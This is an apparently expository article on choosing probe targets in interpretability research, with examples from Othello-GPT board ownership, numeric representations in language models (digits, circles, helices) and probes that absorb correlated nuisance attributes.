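The nonlinear probe correctly showed that the board can be decoded from Othello-GPT and that the network acquired this information in training. The same kind of probe had an error rate of at least 25.4% on an untrained network, and it should have done better than that if it had been working out the board from the moves by itself. The interventions also showed that the network's predictions depend on the information.

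The probe did not show that the network stores colour, or that it stores anything nonlinearly. Nanda guessed that the MLP probe reads "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and computes their XOR. He didn't examine the probe's internals to check, but the algebra shows that it could easily compute this.

The interventions couldn't settle whether the network stores colour or ownership. At any given position t is fixed, so flipping a disc's colour is the same change as flipping its owner. Gradient descent can therefore switch the colour probe's output from black to white, without disturbing the other squares, by reversing m for that square. An intervention through a colour probe should work even if the network stores only a disc's owner.

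An information measure couldn't have distinguished the targets either. Any two of colour, owner and turn determine the third, so colour and turn together contain exactly as much information as owner and turn. The targets differ only in how easily a linear readout, or a later layer of the network, can extract them.

Other evidence suggests that the network computes ownership directly. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. Such heads can gather one side's moves without determining which colour that side is. In the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, almost every head in layers 3 and 4 was one of these two types.

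*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second copy of the board by removing the directions used by a three-way linear probe at layer 5 and training a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, so there was apparently no other linear copy, though a linear probe couldn't have found one stored as a product.

### What the rules already implied

A researcher could have predicted the better target from the rules. Swapping the colour of every disc and passing the turn to the other player reverses c and t but leaves m and the legal moves unchanged. The legal moves therefore depend only on which squares are empty and who owns the discs on the others. As Hazineh and colleagues point out, the rules for a legal move refer only to your pieces and your opponent's.

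Storing ownership also simplifies the computation, because one neuron can detect on either player's turn that the discs at D1 and E2 make C0 legal. A network that stored colour would need one pattern for black's turns and another for white's.

Before Nanda's result, researchers disagreed about whether the representation was linear. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing a computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, expected a nonlinear one. The paper Wattenberg later co-wrote with Nanda warns of "projecting our preconceptions" and concedes that "mine" and "yours" are sensible in hindsight.

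The same paper argues more generally that whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on the variable the researcher names. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. We think it is usually better to start with the variable in the task's own formula, because later layers have to use whatever the network stores.

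Symmetry only helps to find variables that are sufficient for the output, and a network can store others too. Nanda and colleagues also decoded which discs the last move had flipped, with F1 scores of up to 97% (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct). Given the current board, this information isn't needed to find the legal moves, but the network uses it. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs reduced the average error on the corresponding altered board from 1.686 to 0.486.

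From about move 30, Othello-GPT increasingly often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board, so it does not always need the whole board to find them. A simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal. Interventions on ownership still worked in these positions, averaging 0.112 errors against 1.988 without them, so the network uses the board there too.

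Even with the right target, an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that the network uses the information at that layer. Hazineh and colleagues found that their owner probe was at or near its highest accuracy in the last two layers, where changing the encoded board had no effect on the next move. Their one-layer network also encoded ownership linearly but didn't appear to use it.

### Tensor product probes

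An owner probe for the whole board consists of 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a state. Nothing in this list reflects the fact that "D1 is mine" and "D1 is yours" concern the same square, or that "D1 is mine" and "E2 is mine" concern the same owner. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that includes this structure. It has three parts:

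- a vector r for each of the 64 squares;
- a vector f for each of the three states, which are "current player", "opponent" and "empty";
- a linear map that turns the activation h into a matrix B, called the binding matrix.

The score for square s being in state k is

score(s, k) = rₛᵀ B fₖ.

The name comes from tensor product representations, a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for encoding structured objects in neural networks. In that scheme, the matrix for a board is the sum of rₛfᵀ over all squares, where f is the vector for the state of square s.

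With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, the probe reached 99% accuracy at layer 7, but one number per state wasn't enough. The probe had 56,582 parameters, while the ordinary linear probes had 98,304. The three state vectors are easy to interpret, since one principal component separates empty from occupied squares and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

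The target is still ownership. Lee and colleagues call the state vectors "color embeddings" for simplicity, but their labels are relative to the player to move. The probe is also still linear in the activation h. B is a linear function of h, so for any fixed square and state, the score is a weighted sum of the entries of h. If the labels were black, white and empty, this probe would fail for the same reason as an ordinary linear one.

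The probe adds evidence about how the 192 directions relate to one another. Lee and colleagues calculated the direction that the new probe implies for each square and state, and compared it with the direction from the independently trained linear probe. With 64 numbers per square, the two sets of directions were almost identical, but this is unsurprising because a probe of that size can store the linear probes in another form. The directions still matched closely with 56 numbers per square, which is too few for the probe to do this.

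They also checked whether any compression of the linear probes would do as well. Cutting the linear probes down to 80 independent directions, which takes about as many parameters as the 52-number version, reduced accuracy to 85%. They needed 120 directions to get back to 99%. The comparison is a little unfair to the linear probes, because they were trimmed only after training, while the tensor product probe was trained within its limits. A linear probe trained from the start with 80 directions might score higher than 85%.

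The square vectors reflect the shape of the board, although the probe receives no information about which squares are adjacent. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to that square's neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. This fell to 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced Othello-GPT's activations with random codes for the same boards, and to 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly assigned states. Some of the structure therefore comes from the statistics of Othello positions, but the network's activations add to it.

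Interventions through the tensor product probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Ordinary linear probes did about equally well, so this result doesn't favour the factored description. Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and owners. They also note that a researcher has to know what structure to look for before building such a probe.

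### When the rules themselves vary

Ownership is well defined in ordinary Othello because the list of moves determines the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers of the same size on several games in which this isn't always so:

- **Classic** is ordinary Othello.
- **NoMidFlip** has the same rule for legal moves, but only the outermost two discs in a trapped line flip.
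- **DelFlank** removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. A move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs.
- **Iago** has the rules of Classic but a scrambled vocabulary, so the same token stands for a different square.

Some networks learned one game from 20 million sequences, and others learned two games from 40 million. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were accurate in every game. This supports probing for ownership, but it is an easy test because swapping the colours and the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged in all four games. A game with different rules for black and white would be more informative, because legality would depend on colour as well as ownership.

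Chawla and colleagues also asked whether a network that plays two games stores two boards. The probe directions for Classic and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. For Classic and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, rising above 0.90 at most layers after a rotation to align the two sets. For Classic and Iago, rotation raised it from chance level (0.03) to 0.98. Rotation alone raises the similarity of random directions to 0.68, so only the excess over 0.68 counts as evidence. A probe from Classic could also change the board in NoMidFlip or DelFlank almost as effectively as that game's own probe, which is a stronger result.

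Probing is difficult when a sequence of moves is legal in two games but leads to different boards. The same disc might be "mine" under the rules of Classic and "yours" under those of NoMidFlip. The ownership label therefore depends on a third factor, the game, which the researcher sets by choosing which game's program computes the labels.

In the network trained on Classic and NoMidFlip, probes could decode both sets of labels to some extent. Probes for the NoMidFlip board could recover squares on which the two games disagreed, most accurately at layer 5, but their accuracy fell as the game went on. The network also encoded the probability of each game linearly from layer 5 onwards. Chawla and colleagues traced much of this signal to the MLP in layer 4, whose output was large for squares on which the games disagreed and close to zero for the others. They then steered the components they had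 identified, using sequences that were still legal in both games, and measured the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of them. Classic's share of that probability rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they steered towards Classic, and fell to 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip.

The network trained on Classic and DelFlank behaved differently, mainly representing the Classic board on long sequences that are legal in both games. Such sequences almost never come from DelFlank, since only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games would still be legal in Classic at move 10. On these sequences, the Classic probe was about 99% accurate at layer 5 and the DelFlank probe about 67%. The DelFlank probe scored lower because its labels describe the DelFlank board. It was accurate on ordinary DelFlank games, so its low score here doesn't mean that the network failed to represent the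 board. Steering towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77.4%.

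## Numbers: size, digits or position on a circle

A researcher can train a probe to predict a number's size, its separate digits or its position on a circle. As with colour and ownership in Othello, a linear probe may predict one of these almost perfectly and fail on another. The best target also changes between tokens and layers, because a language model that adds two numbers replaces them with their sum at some point.

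### Three targets for the number 47

On a circle of period T, a number x has an angle of 360° × x/T. The probe targets are the cosine and sine of that angle, so the researcher trains two linear probes and calculates the angle from their outputs. On the period-10 circle, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, so 47 is at 47 × 36° = 1,692°, which is four full turns plus 252°. The number 57 is one full turn further, at the same position on the circle.

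| Size | Tens digit | Units digit | Angle, period 10 | Angle, period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 4 | 7 | 252° | 169.2° |
| 48 | 4 | 8 | 288° | 172.8° |
| 57 | 5 | 7 | 252° | 205.2° |

A probe on the period-10 circle can't separate 47 from 57, but it easily separates 47 from 48. A size probe places all three close together and has trouble recovering exact values. The numbers from 0 to 999 have a standard deviation of about 289, so a size probe with an R² of 0.99 still has a typical error of 29. Reducing that error to 0.5 would require an R² of 0.999997. On the period-10 circle, the reading can be off by almost 18° and still give the right digit.

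### Probing for digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, probed Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the numbers up to 2,000. They wrote each number in a given base and trained a separate circular probe for each digit, using 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for testing. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. In base 2000 the whole number is a single digit, so one circle has to encode its exact value. These are some of the accuracies that Levy and Geva report, averaged over all but the earliest layers:

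| Base | 2 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The result holds for both Llama, which has a single token for every number up to 999, and Mistral, which splits numbers into digits, so it doesn't depend on the network receiving the digits separately. Linear probes showed similar trends but were less accurate. The circular probes for Llama also decoded the number words "zero" to "fifty" with up to 68.6% accuracy, without any training on words.

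The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other bases. A number near 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2, and if errors were independent, an accuracy of 0.16 would mean about 85% of individual digits were right. In base 2000, neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart, so a rough record of size would fail the test. Zhu, Dai and Sui argue for such a record in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2025). According to Levy and Geva, Zhu, Dai and Sui's linear probes gave values that correlated highly with the true ones but were rarely exact. The two findings are compatible if the models store approximate size as well as digits.

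Size may be the more useful target for comparisons. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2025), El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues studied questions such as which of two footballers was born first. They found low-dimensional linear subspaces for the relevant attribute and influenced the comparison by changing activations within them.

The models' mistakes are further evidence that they represent numbers as digits. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o made similar errors on sums of fifteen numbers. When Llama had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94% of the time if they differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds.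 If Llama were comparing noisy sizes, it should have been least accurate for the units.

However, errors close to the right answer don't necessarily mean that a network represents numbers by size. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work on ten-digit addition in which answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes a carry signal across a digit boundary.

To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and reversed the activation along one digit's two probe directions at layer 3. Half a turn adds 5 to a digit, modulo 10, so reversing the tens should change the answer to 325. The output was exactly right in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close in about half. A comparable intervention on linear size was exactly right in less than 1%. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact success suggests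 that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

### Features that need two dimensions

Days of the week and months suit circular targets because they repeat. Suppose a network places the seven days evenly on a circle and a researcher probes for the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The best linear probe has an R² of 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. Linear probes for the cosine and sine of the day's angle have an R² of 1.

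One could object that a circle is just two ordinary features, one for each axis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for this. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude may be an example.
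- The parts are never active together, and one has fewer dimensions than the whole feature. A set of directions with one for each breed of dog is an example.

A circle meets neither condition. If the cosine is 0, the sine has to be 1 or −1, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. The points also don't concentrate along a line through the centre, as they would if only one part were active at a time.

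Real activations rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations, and a value of 0 means the feature splits into independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. A feature that is hard to split has a high separability index and a low mixture index. For days of the week in GPT-2, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.475.

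They used these scores to search for circles without naming a target in advance. They started with a sparse autoencoder, which decomposes activations into many learned directions with few active at once. They then grouped similar directions into 1,000 clusters and scored the activations that each cluster reconstructed. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century, which they had already identified by eye as circles in GPT-2, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

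Like probe scores, these scores depend on the dataset. Latitude and longitude are correlated for towns along a diagonal coast, so they might not split in a dataset of such towns. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is statistical and does not cover how the network uses a feature.

They tested use separately, with questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles but failed at both tasks. The intervention had three steps:

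1. Fit a circular probe for the starting day to the first five principal components of the activation at that day's token.
2. Move the activation to the point on the circle for a different day.
3. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, so that no other record of the day remains.

In the early layers of both models, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. Moving the point off the circle in Mistral showed that the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

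### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a number's size and its position on circles into one description. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums correctly.

To choose the coordinates, they applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different periods, to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360. It had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. They added period 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. Their description of a number a is

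B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

With one circle, this traces a helix as a increases, because the point moves around the circle while its linear coordinate rises. With four circles, they call it a generalized helix.

Unlike a probe, their fit predicts the activation from the number, as h ≈ C·B(a), where C is a fitted matrix. They then gave the model a problem with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with the fit for a, and measured the increase in the score of the correct answer for a. The table gives this increase at the best layer. "PCA" keeps the leading principal components of the true activation, and "polynomial" uses powers of a instead of the helix.

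| Task | True activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the true activation, and the circles alone recover 82%. A polynomial in the number's size recovers 37%. For division by 5, where the answer depends mostly on size, the polynomial does as well as the helix. The helix does worse than PCA on three tasks, so it probably isn't a complete description of how these models represent numbers.

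The circles also contain some information about size. If a network stored only the four circles, the best linear size probe for 0 to 99 would still have an R² of about 0.62, nearly all of it from the period-100 circle. A size probe's score is therefore evidence for a separate linear coordinate only if it is higher than this.

Digits and circles are equally hard to tell apart. Placing the units digit on a circle gives the period-10 circle. Placing the tens digit on a circle gives an angle that jumps by 36° every ten numbers, while the period-100 angle turns by 3.6° at every number. After a fixed rotation, these two angles never differ by more than 16.2°, and the digit can be read correctly as long as the difference is less than 18°. Without noise, a tens-digit probe could therefore be perfect on a network that stores only the period-100 angle. With noise, it should fail most often on numbers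 ending in 0 or 9, which a researcher could check. The models' errors don't distinguish the two descriptions, because an error of 10 leaves the period-10 angle unchanged and so fits both.

### Peaks that a probe can't use

Fourier peaks alone are weak evidence for a circular target. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on the same text, then probed their initial vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 to predict the remainder after division by 10. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100, a transformer scored 85, while an LSTM with a larger period-10 Fourier peak scored at chance.

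The peak reflects how far apart the average vectors for the ten remainders are. A linear probe also needs numbers with the same remainder to lie close together relative to that distance. In the LSTM, they were too spread out. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the text has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark's conclusion is better supported because they also intervened on the fitted coordinates.

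Other work supports circular targets in a wider range of models. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes built from sine and cosine waves to decode numbers in ordinary text from six models in three families. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues found that the precision of number embeddings, as measured by their probe, explains a large portion of errors in elementary arithmetic.

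### Where the sum replaces the addends

In GPT-J, the right target at the last token of "a + b =" changes from one layer to the next. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe four stages:

1. The helices for a and b form at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer.

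At some layers, the nine coordinates for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

Building the new helix requires a fused quantity. Let x and y be the angles of a and b on the same circle. The coordinates of the sum are

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For 47 + 36, the angles on the period-10 circle are x = 252° and y = 216°. The cosine of their sum is (−0.309)(−0.809) − (−0.951)(−0.588) = −0.309, and the sine is 0.951. These are the coordinates of 108°, the angle for 3, which is the units digit of 83. On the period-2 circle, the same formula computes the XOR of the two numbers' parities, because a sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is odd.

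The size of the sum would be a poor target for locating this step because, like the difference a − b in the first worked example, it can be read linearly from a and b before the network combines them. The angle of the sum avoids this problem in the same way as a centred product. If a and b vary independently and evenly around the circle, a linear probe for its cosine, cos(x + y), has an R² of 0 on the two separate helices and 1 on the new one.

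Kantamneni and Tegmark found the inputs and outputs of this step but couldn't isolate the multiplication, so it is still a hypothesis that GPT-J uses the identity. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic can reach the same angle by other methods. The helix for a + b explained less of the computation in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer to locating the multiplication in Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the model's MLP neurons multiplies two readings of the activation, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. The researchers identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that form groups for periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. On questions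 about days, months and hours, about 17 of the 28 have a separate reading for each addend and multiply the two readings. On plain addition, both readings of every neuron respond to both addends, so the individual products are harder to identify.

### August plus six is fourteen

Llama-3.1-8B answers a question such as "What month is six months after August?" by combining the month and the offset at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found that the answer's angle on a circle of period 12 is the wrong probe target at that layer. The circle for the starting month is present at that month's own token, but a circle for the answer doesn't appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

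It computes 8 + 6 = 14 there, and later layers convert 14 to February. On a period-12 circle, 14 and 2 have the same angle, but on a period-10 circle they are at 144° and 72°. To check whether the model represents 14 or 2, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the last token's activation from month questions into ordinary addition problems. The model then gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a month question produced February.

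The number target also helps explain mistakes. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, the same procedure still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. Given "twenty months after October", for instance, the model could compute 30 and still name the wrong month. A researcher who probed only for the final month would miss that the addition had worked.

These results are consistent with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day or month at its own token. Such a change should alter the answer whether later layers rotate the circle or convert the month to a number and add. The interventions are therefore evidence that the circle identifies the month, but not that the model adds on the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral 7B might still add days or months on their own circles. They also did not determine how Llama converts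 14 to February.

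## When the probe also measures a correlated attribute

A probe can mislead even when its target is reasonable and the network stores exactly that variable. If restaurant reviews that praise the food usually praise the service too, a probe trained on them to predict sentiment about service may learn a mixture of the two, so its score also depends on sentiment about food, the nuisance attribute. High held-out accuracy doesn't rule this out.

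### Two scores with a perfect AUROC

Let T be 1 if a review is positive about the service and 0 if it is negative, and let N be the same for the food. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compares two scores, T and T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. Under the second, every review with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every review with T = 0 scores at most α, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank every positive review above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1. With α = 0.5, the values are:

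| Service | Food | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1 | 1.5 |
| Positive | Negative | 1 | 1.0 |
| Negative | Positive | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.75 also gives both scores perfect accuracy, whatever the mix of reviews. But rewriting only the sentence about food changes the second score by 0.5, half as much as a change in service would.

### Why training favours a mixture

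A mixture can improve the fit. Code T and N as 1 and −1, and let r be their correlation. Suppose the network stores them along perpendicular directions, so that a probe can read each one separately, but both readings contain independent noise with variance σ². The least-squares probe for T then gives the reading of N a weight, relative to the reading of T, of

rσ² / (1 + σ² − r²).

When a probe's reading of the target T is noisy, the probe also puts weight on a correlated nuisance attribute N, because N provides a second, indirect reading of T. The weight on N relative to the weight on T is zero if there is no correlation or no noise. If N matches T in 90% of examples, their correlation r is 0.8, and with a noise variance of σ² = 0.25 the relative weight is 0.33.

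Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a max-margin probe can use a correlated attribute even when this doesn't make the probe more accurate. A max-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if a linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly.

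For example, suppose the readings of T and N are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for the common combinations, and (3, −1) and (−3, 1) for the rare ones. A clean probe, which uses only the T reading, classifies every example correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both readings equally also classifies every example correctly, but with a margin of 1.41, so max-margin training selects it. If only N changes in the first example, the readings become (1, −1) and the selected probe's score falls to zero, which is the decision boundary. The theorem requires the nuisance to separate the classes among the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary, as N does here.

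Perfect separation is common when activations have more entries than there are training examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found it for all 148 objects they probed in ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with each object and 50 without it. They were studying concept activation vectors (CAVs), directions in activation space that point from inputs without a concept towards inputs with it. Researchers usually take a CAV from the weights of a linear probe.

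To test how much a concept activation vector (CAV) might depend on correlated attributes, researchers trained a probe for an object, such as a horse, and collected images without the object that the probe wrongly labelled as positive. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives. Although none of the second probe's training images contained the object, it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the standard probe. The two probes' directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs of "sink" and "toilet".

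Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they attribute much of the standard probes' accuracy to spurious correlations. The second probe's positive examples were the first probe's false positives. If the first probe had found a pure horse direction, those false positives would be images that happened to score highly along it, such as pictures of cows, and the second probe would still have recovered a similar direction. The experiment does show that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without training on any examples of the concept.

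### Editing only the nuisance

Klein measured the mixture more directly, by changing the nuisance in a text and recording how far the probe's score moved. The experiment had four settings:

- In CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, the target was sentiment about service and the nuisance was sentiment about food. People wrote the edits.
- In BiasBios, a set of short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. A language model changed the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names.
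- In Amazon product reviews, the target was negative sentiment and the nuisance was the presence of a negation such as "not". A language model rephrased the text, for instance from "doesn't work" to "fails".
- In the same reviews with the same target, the nuisance was whether the writer used the first person.

Klein used two language models to judge each pair of texts, without indicating which text had been edited. One of the models had also generated the BiasBios and Amazon edits. Klein kept a pair only if both models classified the target as unchanged, with no other major change of meaning and no loss of fluency. Both also had to classify the nuisance as changed, except in the Amazon settings, where Klein checked this with a word list. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms.

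The probed models were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each, Klein averaged the residual stream over the tokens of a text at seven depths and fitted 70 linear probes per setting, using logistic regression, differences between class means and partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that first compresses the activations. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training examples. Klein compared four measures:

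- decodability, the AUROC for the target on held-out data with the same correlation;
- leakage, which is how far the score's AUROC for the nuisance departs from 0.5 among texts with the same target label;
- conflict, the AUROC for the target using only texts in which target and nuisance disagree;
- nuisance sensitivity, the average change in the score when only the nuisance changes, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes on uncorrelated data.

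A sensitivity of 0 means the nuisance edit causes no net shift in the score, and 1 means it moves the score as far as a change of class does. The score T + 0.5N has a sensitivity of 0.5, but its conflict AUROC is perfect because conflict examples score 1.0 when T = 1 and 0.5 when T = 0. The conflict test can therefore miss a mixture when there is little noise.

The next table covers only probes statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, meaning the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lay within 0.01 of zero. Each pair of figures is for Qwen and Gemma.

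| Target / nuisance | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.966, 0.979 | 9, 8 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 65, 61 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 45, 60 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Sentiment / first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 27, 49 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

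For equally accurate service probes in Qwen, rewriting only the part about food moved the score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes, while placebo edits typically moved it by 1% to 6%. Testing the probes with edits to service doesn't reveal this sensitivity to food, because every near-best service probe also responded fully to those edits, by 84% to 119% of the same distance.

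Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to the correlated attribute ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Both extremes came from Gemma, where more accurate service probes tended to be less sensitive to food (−0.61) and more accurate occupation probes tended to be more sensitive to gender (+0.38). These correlations are rough because many of the probes differ only in their settings, but since the sign changes, accuracy is a poor guide to which probe to choose.

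Before Klein resampled the Amazon reviews, negations appeared in 64% of the negative ones and 30% of the positive ones, while first-person wording was about equally common in both. With the same artificial correlation in the training data, probes were still more sensitive to first-person wording (a median of 0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). The probes' reliance on the nuisance attribute therefore comes from their training data and doesn't require a natural association between target and nuisance.

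The edits are the weakest part of the evidence. The service results come from 86 accepted pairs, and the judges rejected about half of the edits that human labelers marked correct. Near-best service probes in Qwen had sensitivities of 0.46 to 0.89 with this filter and 0.61 to 1.15 without it. The filter affects the size of the effect but hardly changes which probes are most sensitive. In the negation setting, two other language models rated 12% to 22% of accepted edits as wrong, often because a phrase with an added negation expressed a weaker opinion.

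### Balancing the training data

The simplest fix is to train the probe on data in which the nuisance matches the target half of the time. In the occupation and Amazon settings, this reduced the net sensitivity of near-best probes to between −0.08 and 0.08. For service probes in Qwen, the remaining net sensitivity was 0.02 to 0.28.

Balancing can leave much less data. If the nuisance matches the target in 90% of 2,000 examples, they differ in only 200, so a balanced subset contains at most 400. Klein avoided this shortage by drawing from a larger pool. The best AUROC was also lower with balanced data (0.924 instead of 0.966 for service in Qwen), but the higher score came from test data in which food helped to predict service, so not all of the drop reflects a worse probe.

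Part of the remaining sensitivity to the correlated attribute comes from how the network stores the factors. For the restaurant reviews, the service and food directions had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, even though Klein computed the food direction among reviews with the same service label. A probe that reads along the service direction therefore also picks up food, no matter how balanced its training data is. The size of this overlap predicted the food sensitivity of the difference-of-means probes with an average error of 0.11.

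Logistic regression can correct for overlap by choosing weights that cancel the food direction. With balanced data, the logistic probe selected for accuracy had a food sensitivity of 0.13 in Qwen and almost exactly zero in Gemma. But logistic regression failed to correct for overlap in noisy synthetic data. As Klein increased the overlap between the two directions, the sensitivity of standard probes rose by more than 0.8, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

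Net sensitivity can also be near zero because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. For typical service probes trained on balanced data in Qwen, the average signed shift was 0.07, while the average absolute shift was 0.25. The placebo figure was 0.06, although the placebo edits changed less text.

### Erasing the nuisance

Another fix is concept erasure, which removes information about the correlated attribute from the activations before the researcher trains the probe. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for that attribute, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats until no linear probe can predict the attribute.

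Kumar and colleagues showed that deleting a nuisance probe's direction can also delete the target. By their theorem, that direction may be a mixture of the nuisance attribute's direction and the target's. If the probe weights the readings of the target T and the nuisance attribute N equally, deleting its direction leaves only the difference between the readings, which is zero for every example in which they match.

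They tested INLP on text classifiers that didn't use the nuisance at all, so a correct erasure should have left the predictions unchanged. In one case, the task was to detect contradictions and the nuisance was the presence of negation words. INLP reduced the classifier to chance whenever contradictions and negation words were correlated. For two tasks on tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early didn't solve the problem, because in synthetic data the first few rounds made the classifier depend on a nuisance it had previously ignored.

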